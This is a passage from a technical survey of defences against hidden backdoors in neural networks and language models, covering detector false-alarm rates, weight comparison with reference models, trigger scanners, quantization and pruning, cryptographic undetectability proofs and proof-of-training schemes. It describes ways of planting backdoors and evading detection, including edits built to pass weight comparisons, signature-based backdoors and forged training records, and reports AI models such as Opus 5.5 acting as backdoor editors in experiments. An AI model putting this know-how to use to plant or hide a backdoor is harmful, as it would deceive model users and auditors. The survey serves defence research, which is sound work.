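Nobody knows what share of public models contain a hidden edit. Suppose 1 in 1,000 do in a collection of 100,000 models, and every edit is of the kind the five-feature detector was built to find. The detector catches about 91 of the 100 edited models, but it also flags 9.7 per cent of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 9,670. Only 0.9 per cent of the 9,761 flagged models are actually edited.

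For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector achieves this rate, researchers would need to run it on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas the Lazarus test used 31.

The AI auditors do somewhat better by this measure. In the same collection, about 7 per cent of Astra's accusations and 3 per cent of Opus 5.5's would be true. But Astra's figure is based on one false accusation and Opus 5.5's on two, so both are very uncertain.

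A second check would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In that case, if Astra audited every model that the five-feature detector flagged, about 41 per cent of the models that failed both tests would contain an edit. The real figure is likely to be lower, because both methods examine the same weights and the same oddities may cause errors in both. The audits could also take 19,500 hours of computing, at up to two hours each.

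A negative result also lowers the probability that a model contains an edit. Among models that pass the five-feature detector, about 1 in 10,500 would contain one, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. Among those that Opus 5.5 classifies as clean, the figure would be about 1 in 2,300, so the risk falls by only a little more than half.

The detector is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a model. If an investigator puts the chance that the model contains a Lazarus edit at 10 per cent, an alarm raises it to about 51 per cent.

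### Comparison with a reference model

All these difficulties arise because the defender doesn't know what the model's weights should be. With a trusted original, a defender can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and look only at the differences. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited several language models, using gradients to choose which rows of weights to change. In one model, Phi-2, the edit changed 6,092 of 2.78 billion weights. Subtraction revealed this edit immediately, while testing the model on eight ordinary prompts did not, because its most likely next token was always the same as the original's.

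Tanveer's test measures how much each row of a weight matrix has changed and gives the row a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its change exceeds the average. The test flags any row that scores above 3. The highest score for Phi-2 was 226.

That score mostly reflects how few rows the edit touched. If a fraction p of the rows change by the same amount and the others stay as they were, each changed row scores

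z = √((1 − p) / p)

The size of the change cancels out of the formula, so an attacker can't escape this test by making a sparse edit smaller. Phi-2's vocabulary table has 51,200 rows, and for one changed row the formula gives 226.27, exactly the score in the study. To keep the score below 3 with changes of equal size, the attacker would have to alter about a tenth of the rows.

An edit spread evenly over a whole grid might avoid high row scores, but methods such as ROME make a rank-one change, which leaves a different trace. When Tanveer made an edit of this type in GPT-2, the edited weights differed from the originals almost entirely by one pattern repeated across the rows. One row also scored 17.

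The comparison works best when the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy. Someone who downloads a third-party upload of a public model can compare it with the developer's own release, and a company that suspects an insider can compare its model with an earlier saved copy. Any difference is suspicious, and the defender can repair the model by restoring the original. If the uploader of a quantized model has stated which tool and settings they used, a defender can also check that model by quantizing the original in the same way and comparing the two.

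The comparison is much less informative if the uploader has fine-tuned the model or merged it with another, because many weights will then differ for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues suggest checking how the weights differ, since fine-tuning changes many weights a little and an edit like theirs changes a few lists a lot. Tanveer compared three altered versions of one Llama model with 3 billion weights. The last column shows how often the attacker's text appeared in 39 outputs sampled without the trigger.

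| Version | Weight grids changed | Highest row score | Flagged | Outputs with the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | Yes | 0 of 39 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 196 | 14.6 | Yes | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes | Not reported |

The direct edit stands out because it changed only three grids. But the test also flagged the harmless version, and its row scores barely distinguished harmless fine-tuning from poisoned fine-tuning. An attacker could make a direct edit harder to isolate by also fine-tuning the model, which would change many more grids. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so it can't show how often a defender would be misled.

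A reference model is also useful only if it is clean. If the developer's own release contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights from those of an exact copy gives all zeros, so the comparison does not reveal the backdoor.

### Edits made to avoid the comparison

Tanveer also tried to build backdoors that would pass the comparison. Each attempt kept every row's score below 3, spread the change over many rows, penalised changes dominated by one pattern, or combined these limits. None of the nine completed attempts made a model produce the attacker's exact text.

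One of the nine failures reveals little about the effect of the limits, because the same method also failed on that model without them. In the other eight cases, the method worked without the limits, which suggests that hiding from the comparison makes the edit harder, at least for an attacker who chooses changes greedily, one row at a time. A method that plans the whole edit in advance might do better. The attempts also stopped after 2,000 or 5,000 steps, and a tenth attempt ran out of memory.

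The result applies only to comparison with an original. It doesn't show that the five-feature detector is hard to evade, because Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on edits that weren't designed to evade it. Some versions of their attack lack part of what it looks for. In one, training started from the neurons' original weights, so the gate and up lists were not identical at the start. Another edited 60 neurons instead of six or seven. Neither was among the 114 edited models in the detection test.

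### Scanners that look for the trigger

Other methods run the suspect model and try to set off the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner exploits poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and needs neither the original model nor any knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for word selection. A poisoned model often repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.

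The scanner then puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model gives the string little attention when it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer. Finally, the scanner flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

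Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. Most misses occurred because the trigger never reached the list of candidates or did not rank among the best ten.

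That list depends on the model having learned its backdoor through fine-tuning, which Bullwinkel and colleagues state as an assumption. If an attacker instead calculated the edit and wrote it into the weights, the model has no poisoned examples to repeat, so the later steps have nothing to test.

The last column of the Llama comparison supports this reasoning. Tanveer used a smaller probe based on the same idea, and the poisoned model produced the attacker's text in 31 of 39 outputs, while the edited model never did. The test covered only one model of each kind and used far fewer outputs than the scanner's 510. Editing a different part of the model, the table that turns tokens into numbers, gave different results, so some edits may leak recognisable text.

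The second half of the scanner could still be useful, because an edited model that writes a fixed text when the trigger appears should also become more predictable and depart from its normal answer. A defender would need another source of candidate triggers, and might look for clues in the weights. In the trial with the accidental hint, Claude Opus 5 recovered the attacker's text by inspecting the edited model, though the text doesn't reveal the trigger.

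Neural Sentinel, Tanveer's own scanner, tries rare and reserved tokens from the model's vocabulary as candidate triggers in various chat settings. It searches the replies for anything that resembles a command, without running it. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds such a command, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker oddities, and "clean" if it finds neither.

In a test on 22 models without originals for comparison, the scanner labelled four of the five edited models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Like Astra, it could correctly identify some edited models but could not confirm that any model was clean. Rare tokens produce unusual activations in clean models too, so the "suspicious" label carried almost no information.

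Neural Sentinel was right about all four models it judged to be backdoored, but Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules after seeing results from these models, and several of the edited ones were variants of the same Llama model. The scanner also searches for a limited set of triggers and effects. Lazarus can use an ordinary string as its trigger, which a search through rare tokens would probably miss. Neural Sentinel labelled the GPT-2 model with the ROME-style edit only "suspicious" because its strongest verdict requires a command.

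### Does quantization remove the edit?

Many users already quantize their models, and the rounding could remove a backdoor if the edited weights round to the same values as the originals. In a simple 8-bit version, the rounding step for a grid of weights is its largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01. An edit that raised a weight from 0.031 to 0.034 would disappear, because both values round to 0.03.

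A large edited weight has the opposite effect, surviving quantization but degrading the rest of the model. If the attacker sets one weight to 12.7, the quantization step becomes 0.1, and every ordinary weight of 0.03 rounds to zero.

Tanveer applied this kind of rounding to three edited models that had reliably reproduced the attacker's text. After 8-bit rounding, none produced the whole text, though Phi-2 still wrote the first two-thirds. After 4-bit rounding, all three scored zero. Tanveer did not measure whether the models were still useful after rounding. Simple 4-bit rounding leaves only 15 possible values for a whole grid, which could easily ruin a model.

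Dabholkar and colleagues quantized six of their edited vision-language models with a standard library and tested them using 50 images. The table gives, in per cent, the attack success rate followed by the share of ordinary images on which the edited model agreed with the unedited one at the same precision.

| Edited model | Editor | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus 5.5 | 100, at least 98 | 100, 98 |
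| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | Calls every image safe, 62 | 3, 89 |
| QwenGuard | Opus 5.5 | 0, 98 | Mostly garbled output, 0 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos 5.2 | Garbled output, 0 | Mostly garbled output, 5 |
| PaliGemma | Opus 5.5 | 96, 74 | 0, 39 |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus 5.5 | 0, 78 | 0, 2 |

The paper's own figures include an exception to its conclusion that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness. At 4 bits, the QwenGuard model edited by Opus 5.5 lost its backdoor and still agreed with the original on 98 per cent of ordinary images. The ShieldGemma model edited by Mythos 5.2 was nearly another exception at 8 bits, where the backdoor worked 3 per cent of the time and the model agreed with the original on 89 per cent of ordinary images.

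A defender couldn't have predicted either success. The QwenGuard model that 4-bit quantization repaired became useless at 8 bits, even though 8-bit rounding normally changes the weights less. This may be because the two formats choose their rounding steps differently. A model can also remain damaged when the attack success rate is zero. At 4 bits, Qwen2-VL no longer gave the attacker's chosen answer, but the trigger still corrupted every answer.

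The failures could help with detection, because the unedited models worked at both precisions. If a downloaded model breaks when quantized and models of the same design normally don't, its owner has a reason to investigate. An attacker could avoid this warning by testing the edit at common precisions first. One of the ShieldGemma edits worked at both precisions, although no such testing was reported.

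### Does pruning remove it?

Lazarus relies on neurons that the model can spare, so it looks as vulnerable to pruning as DFBA was in image networks. Zeng and colleagues discuss pruning as the most closely related defence but did not test it, so their results don't show whether Lazarus would survive it. The outcome depends on how the defender ranks the neurons and how many they remove.

Tanveer tested simple pruning on the three working edits described above, switching off the least active rows without fine-tuning afterwards. Switching off 1 per cent of the rows stopped the Llama model and Phi-4-mini from producing the attacker's text. Phi-2 still produced all of it at 1 per cent but not at 5. As with rounding, the study did not measure the pruned models' performance on ordinary tasks, so a defender can't tell from these results whether switching off 5 per cent would harm the model too much.

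Fine-tuning after pruning might remove what is left of the backdoor, as it did in some image networks. Fine-tuning alone did little to BadEdit's backdoors, and it may also do little to Lazarus, whose neurons barely activate on clean text.

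## Can any defence work against every backdoor?

A defence that has to find the backdoor probably can't work against every one. Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can stop every backdoor, and cryptographers have proved a narrower version of that claim. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, then in some kinds of network an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical detector can find. Other theorems show that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger when it arrives, or remove a backdoor without detecting it.

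### The argument that no complete defence exists

Hong and colleagues first consider how much freedom the attacker has. An attacker who alters an image to fool a network with no backdoor might be limited to changing 1,024 pixels by at most 3 per cent each, and researchers have built defences that provably withstand changes that small. But if the attacker can edit the network itself, they can set millions or billions of weights to any value. Since networks can approximate practically any function, the edited one could compute almost anything.

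Checking what a network computes is also hard. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that verifying a network is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. For a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no unknowns, someone can use the logic gates described earlier to build a network with 100 inputs whose last neuron gives a positive output only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A method that could always tell quickly whether any input activates that neuron would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Trying every combination of inputs would take about 10³⁰ tests.

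Hong and colleagues compare the customer to someone who orders a program and receives only the compiled version, without the source code. Tools can detect known malicious code and remove instructions that never run, but no tool finds all new malicious code. They add that some networks that feed their results back into themselves can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about them. That stronger limit doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier, because it stops after a fixed number of steps.

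The paper makes two claims about detection that sound alike:

- For every detector, there is a backdoored network that it misses.
- For every backdoored network, there is a detector that catches it.

Both can be true, but the claim that every backdoored network has a detector is almost trivially true. A program could compare any file with one particular backdoored file and output "backdoored" if they match and "clean" if they don't. It would always catch that network and never raise a false alarm, but only someone who already knew about the backdoor could write it. A defender needs a method for finding the right detector without that knowledge, and Hong and colleagues don't argue that such a method exists.

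### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the puzzles have no fast solution, every fast method fails on some networks, but those could be peculiar networks that nobody would train or sell. Programs routinely solve very large puzzles of this family when they come from practical problems. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have verified networks with a million weights, though often because the networks had been designed to be easy to analyse.

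A verifier also needs a precise property to check, for example that no 4 × 4 patch in the lower right corner makes the network classify a particular picture of a 3 as a 7. "This network has no backdoor" is not precise enough to check, because it depends on the right answer for every possible image.

NP-hardness doesn't help the attacker much either, because an attacker can know that hard cases exist without knowing how to make one. The attacker needs to produce, on demand, a problem that is easy for whoever holds a secret and hard for everyone else, and cryptography provides a way to do this.

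### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key. With the key it can slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell this classifier from one that honest training would have produced. (An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

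How much the bank can see makes a large difference. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. The maker signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key, even after seeing many valid ones.

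The backdoored classifier contains a signature checker that runs alongside the original network and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's answer. On all other inputs the backdoored classifier and the original agree, so a tester can find a difference only by finding a valid signature. If one signature in 2¹²⁸ were valid, a tester who tried a billion random ones a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one.

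The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Even a bank that had all the weights could not find an input on which the two classifiers differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. Trigger reconstruction therefore cannot work against this backdoor, whatever search method it uses. But a bank that could read the weights might well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made no effort to hide, and remove it. A detector with the secret key built in would also expose the backdoor at once. Hong and colleagues' claim that every backdoored network has a detector therefore holds even here, but the bank cannot build this detector without the key.

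Fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but never changes under gradient-based training. It doesn't change because all its gradients are zero, as they are for the weights around a silent neuron. The proof doesn't cover pruning, and the trick is easy to notice, because a customer who fine-tuned the network would find that none of its weights had changed.

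### Backdoors that the weights cannot reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network. Each has one hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the weights after it. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. A proof of honest training would not rule out this backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

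One of these networks has neurons that use a cosine instead of ReLU. Spotting the pattern in it is as hard as certain problems that newer encryption methods rely on, which involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Spotting the pattern in the other network, which uses ReLU, means solving a problem called sparse PCA. The detector gets many lists of random numbers and has to decide whether they vary slightly too much along one hidden direction that involves only a few positions. If the direction involves 10 positions out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of positions to consider. Computer scientists believe that when the extra variation is weak enough, no efficient method does much better than guessing.

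These backdoors are easy to copy. To trigger the cosine version, the attacker adds the same secret list of numbers to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the list and trigger the backdoor on other inputs. A valid signature, by contrast, works for only one message. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy.

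*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness. The cosine network's backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the owner can.

Their own backdoor does give the attacker an advantage in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random weights that compress the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. The attacker can then add a secret list of ones and minus ones to any input to get a second input for which the network gives almost the same output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find any pair of inputs with outputs that close.

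The assumption about lattices is needed only to show that others can't use the backdoor. The proof that they can't detect it needs no assumption and holds even for a detector with unlimited computing time. Honest networks of this kind also contain such secret lists, so finding one by exhaustive search wouldn't show that the network was backdoored. If n numbers enter the first layer and m leave it, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible detector would be right 55 per cent of the time on an even mixture of the two. However, the attacker gets only pairs of inputs that produce nearly the same output, and no way to make the network assign every input to a target class.

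### From special networks to ordinary ones

Proving that a backdoored network looks like a clean one requires a mathematical description of clean weights. Random layers have such a description by definition, but nobody has one for trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks and acknowledges that it lacks a full proof of undetectability for this reason. Its formal proof covers only an idealised setting.

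*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* avoids the problem by changing what the backdoored network is compared with. The attack edits the fully connected layers of a trained image classifier and adds random noise to the weights it changes. The "honest" network is the original classifier with only the noise added. Distinguishing the backdoored network from the honest one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for a detector that has every weight. The proof also requires that the noise alone never changes the classifier's answers.

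Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the attacker that Hong and colleagues describe, who edits an ordinary finished network. But a defender who has the published original and expects an exact copy can reject both noisy versions without solving sparse PCA, because both differ from the original.

The experiments also fit the theorem poorly. On CIFAR-10 the backdoors worked at least 93 per cent of the time, but clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If the noise alone changes no answers, the honest version loses no accuracy, and a few hundred labelled images would reveal an 8-point difference between it and the backdoored version. The networks with the largest losses therefore presumably don't meet all the theorem's conditions, which in any case describe what happens as layers become ever wider. Existing detectors still did badly. Across nine combinations of network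 and images, Neural Cleanse and two newer methods had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, meaning they were right about 56 per cent of the time.

The main theoretical result for language models, by Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), uses indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. It can turn a backdoor that queries can't reveal into one that the weights can't reveal either. But according to Bogdanov and colleagues, it is far too inefficient for practical use, and the honest models that the backdoored model is compared with must also contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary language models contain none, so a defender who found one would have good reason to be suspicious.

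*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes another approach. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They claim that even a defender with all the weights can't make the hidden behaviour appear. That would defeat any search for the trigger, but a defender might still notice something unusual in the weights.

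### Poisoning cannot lock the defender out

Kaneko's own theorem shows that weight editing has an advantage over poisoning that doesn't depend on any particular defence. Every backdoor contains a rule that determines which inputs count as triggers. If the rule reaches the network only through the labels of poisoned examples, training must work it out from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

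Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender each trained a model on the same number of examples, and Kaneko measured how well each of these models told new triggers from other inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 10,000 triggers in training, where guessing would score 50. The first two rows show the range across the four language models, and the others show averages.

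| What the rule depends on | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of numbers | 86 to 94 | 85 to 93 |
| A secret combination of all the positions | 50 to 51 | 48 to 51 |
| Sentence structure | 86 | 84 |
| Writing style | 79 | 80 |
| Word statistics | 90 | 88 |

The attacker kept a secret in both number rules, so secrecy alone didn't stop the defender. The attacker's models didn't learn the harder rule. They memorised training examples, classifying 82 to 87 per cent of them correctly, but did no better than chance on new ones.

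The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but someone who only suspects that a model has a backdoor does not have them. Kaneko tried to generate them with a trigger-reconstruction method. When the backdoor required one trigger string, or two together, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With three to eight strings the defender needed more, and with ten most attempts failed.

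The theorem does not apply to an attacker who writes the rule directly into the weights, but this helps the attacker only if the rule is hard to learn. Hong and colleagues' square and checkerboard triggers are not hard to learn, because a defender with enough labelled images, with and without the trigger, could train a classifier to recognise them.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender examines each input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger, instead of judging the network in advance.

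Backdoor defence can be modelled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks an ordinary function f from a known class F, and an input distribution. A trigger input x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function f*, also from F, that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

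The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew it from the start could evade detection. Suppose that every function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 on some other input. The defender would see a function with one exceptional input, and that input would look equally random whether or not the attacker had tampered with the function.

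If computing time doesn't matter, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

Θ omits a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which every possible labelling is produced by some function in the class. The class of functions that output 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it has dimension 1, because no cut-off can give the lower of two numbers a 1 and the higher a 0.

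To win, the defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function, learns from them to predict what the answer on the new input should be, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. The defender repeats this with many batches and takes a majority vote. The batches have to be small enough that most contain no input on which f and f* differ. For a class with a dimension of 10 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, batches of about 20,000 inputs give the defender at least a 99.8 per cent chance of winning.

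Real networks are much more flexible. A network with millions of weights typically has a dimension in the millions or more, so the guarantee would require ε to be far below one in a million. Hong and colleagues' edits often reduced clean accuracy by a percentage point or more, which means they changed the network's answer on at least 1 per cent of ordinary images. That is too many for the theorem to give useful protection.

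The method is also too slow in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence is efficient for any class of functions that an efficient program can learn. They also proved that, if programs may consult a shared table of random answers, defence can be efficient for some classes that no efficient program can learn. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for logic circuits of moderate size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits used in this proof, but an attacker who writes weights directly doesn't have to rely on training.

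Their most encouraging example is a defence that does no learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, about one input in a million reaches any given leaf 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1 per cent of inputs need 20 or more questions.

Suppose that the backdoored tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. If the trigger needed fewer than 20 questions in both trees, the two paths together would fix at most 38 features. The trees would then disagree on every input that shared those features, which would be more inputs than the limit allows. So the trigger needs at least 20 questions in one of the trees. Because the trigger was chosen at random, it is very unlikely to need that many in the original tree. The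 defender can therefore reject any input that needs 20 questions or more, and will be wrong at most about 0.1 per cent of the time.

This defence relies on how the tree reaches its answer, much as an auditor might look for a neuron that is silent on almost every input. But Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored logic formula in which every part receives ordinary-looking signals, so checking each part for rare activity would miss the backdoor. A real attacker also usually chooses the trigger, which breaks the game's central rule.

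### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. They build on self-correction, a 1980s technique for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find 37 + 85 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 37 + 60, which is 97, and 85 − 60, which is 25. The user then asks for 97 + 25 and gets 22, the last two digits of 122. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct sum, even if the program is wrong about 37 + 85.

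This works because the errors are scattered at random, but an attacker wouldn't scatter them. If the program gave wrong answers whenever the first number was 37, only 1 per cent of sums would be affected, but 37 + 60 would fail every time, as would 37 plus any other number. To withstand an attacker, the method has to make each question look like a random ordinary input, whatever input the user cares about.

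Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this for tasks in which the right answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the right answer is 3x + 2, and an attacker has made the model answer 90 instead of 14 when x is 4. The defender asks the model about two random points, say 7 and 9, and gets 23 and 29. The line through these answers gives 14 at x = 4. If the attacker has corrupted 1 per cent of inputs, at most about 2 per cent of such pairs contain a bad answer, so the median of the estimates from many pairs is reliable. When the input consists of many numbers, the defender picks two points on a straight line through that input, so that each point on its own looks like a random ordinary input.

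The method needs only the model's answers, so it disables even a perfectly undetectable backdoor, however obfuscated the weights are. It works only if the model is accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with ordinary labelled examples. The defender must also know that the task has the right form and how inputs are distributed (the proofs assume that all are equally likely). The attacker may choose which input to corrupt but not the task itself. In the game that Christiano and colleagues describe, the attacker chooses the task and the input is random.

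The correction can also magnify small errors in the model. For a linear task with n input numbers, the basic guarantee allows the corrected answer's error to be up to 20n times the model's error on most inputs. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, that is a factor of 15,680. The attacker can still steer the answer within this margin of error, though a refined method removes any consistent bias if the noise in the true labels is harmless. A similar method handles polynomials, but for quadratic functions of 784 inputs the factor is around ten million, leaving out a constant multiplier.

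A third method produces a whole clean model. It works for yes-or-no tasks that are close to a combination of a limited number of simple patterns. One example is a task that a decision tree can solve by asking at most 10 questions about an input with 1,024 features. Researchers conjecture that no efficient program can learn such tasks from random examples alone. If they are right, cleaning a suspect model takes less computation than training a new one.

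Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that assumes less about the task. It runs the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This cancels any trigger whose change to the input is much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, or corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen input. More noise blocks larger triggers but makes the network less accurate.

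No method of this kind can work for every task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the right answers follow no pattern, querying a suspect model is no more useful than collecting the same number of new labelled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. The right answers for recognising birds in photographs do follow patterns, but these are nothing like a straight line or a short list of questions about pixels. The paper has no method yet for a task like this, but presents its results as early evidence that self-correction might one day work for real models.

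## What protection is left when a model cannot be cleared?

A user who can't confirm that a model is free of backdoors can still ask for evidence of how it was made, check that nobody has changed it since, and limit the harm it could do. Hong and colleagues expect no defence to stop every backdoor, so they favour having the supplier prove that the network came from exactly the training the customer ordered.

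An edit to the finished weights would break a proof of training, because no step of the agreed training produces that edit. Poisoned examples would not break the proof if they were part of the agreed data. Requiring a proof would therefore push attackers back towards poisoning, which leaves evidence in the data for a defender to inspect.

Hong and colleagues also consider networks designed so that a person can understand the purpose of every connection. They doubt this would be enough, because a connection that serves a useful purpose can also serve a harmful one. And if people could follow the whole network line by line, they could write an ordinary program instead.

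### Replaying part of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a record during training. It includes the weights saved every k steps, which examples each step used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it.

The verifier loads one set of saved weights, W_t, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data, and compares the result, W′_{t+k}, with the weights that the trainer saved at that point. The stretch passes if

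d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The verifier also runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random in the way the trainer claims. If training began from someone else's model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to a random start.

The statistical test would not expose the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid in random starting weights, because no efficient test can. A customer could avoid that problem by supplying the random numbers for those weights.

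If training makes ten passes of 1,000 steps each and the trainer saves the weights every 100 steps, the record holds about 100 copies of the weights, or 1.6 terabytes for a 16-gigabyte model. A verifier who checks one 100-step stretch per pass would repeat 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. Jia and colleagues suggest choosing the stretches in which the weights moved furthest, because forged updates tend to be larger than genuine ones.

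The tolerance is necessary because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the order matter. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. These differences build up over many steps, so even an honest trainer may be unable to reproduce a run exactly.

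The tolerance also makes forgery possible. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a forger who has a finished model but no record of its training. The forger invents a series of saved weights ending in the model, each within δ of the one before, then alters training examples until training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats any stretch of the training, the result is close enough to the next saved weights to pass.

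In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this forgery works only if the verifier is lenient. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the verifier let the weights differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues cut both numbers to about a tenth, the forgery failed. But they also devised forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. Some exploited the tolerance, while others exploited the rule for choosing which stretches to check, which let the forger steer the verifier towards particular ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

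Those forgers wanted to avoid the work of training. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor can train the model honestly, keep a genuine record, and then change the final weights by less than δ. A change as small as the DeepSeek editor's smallest whole-grid edit would fit easily within a 10 per cent tolerance, though a strict verifier would allow much less. The verifier would also be unlikely to pick the stretch of training containing such a small change for checking. Jia and colleagues required that forging a record take at least as much work as training, but this doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to train the model anyway.

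### Proving each step without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and the model, which are short fingerprints that prevent the trainer from substituting something else later. The trainer then expresses each training step as equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them.

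*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version for language models in which the proof fails if the trainer uses unapproved data, skips an update or changes a setting. These systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for hardware noise.

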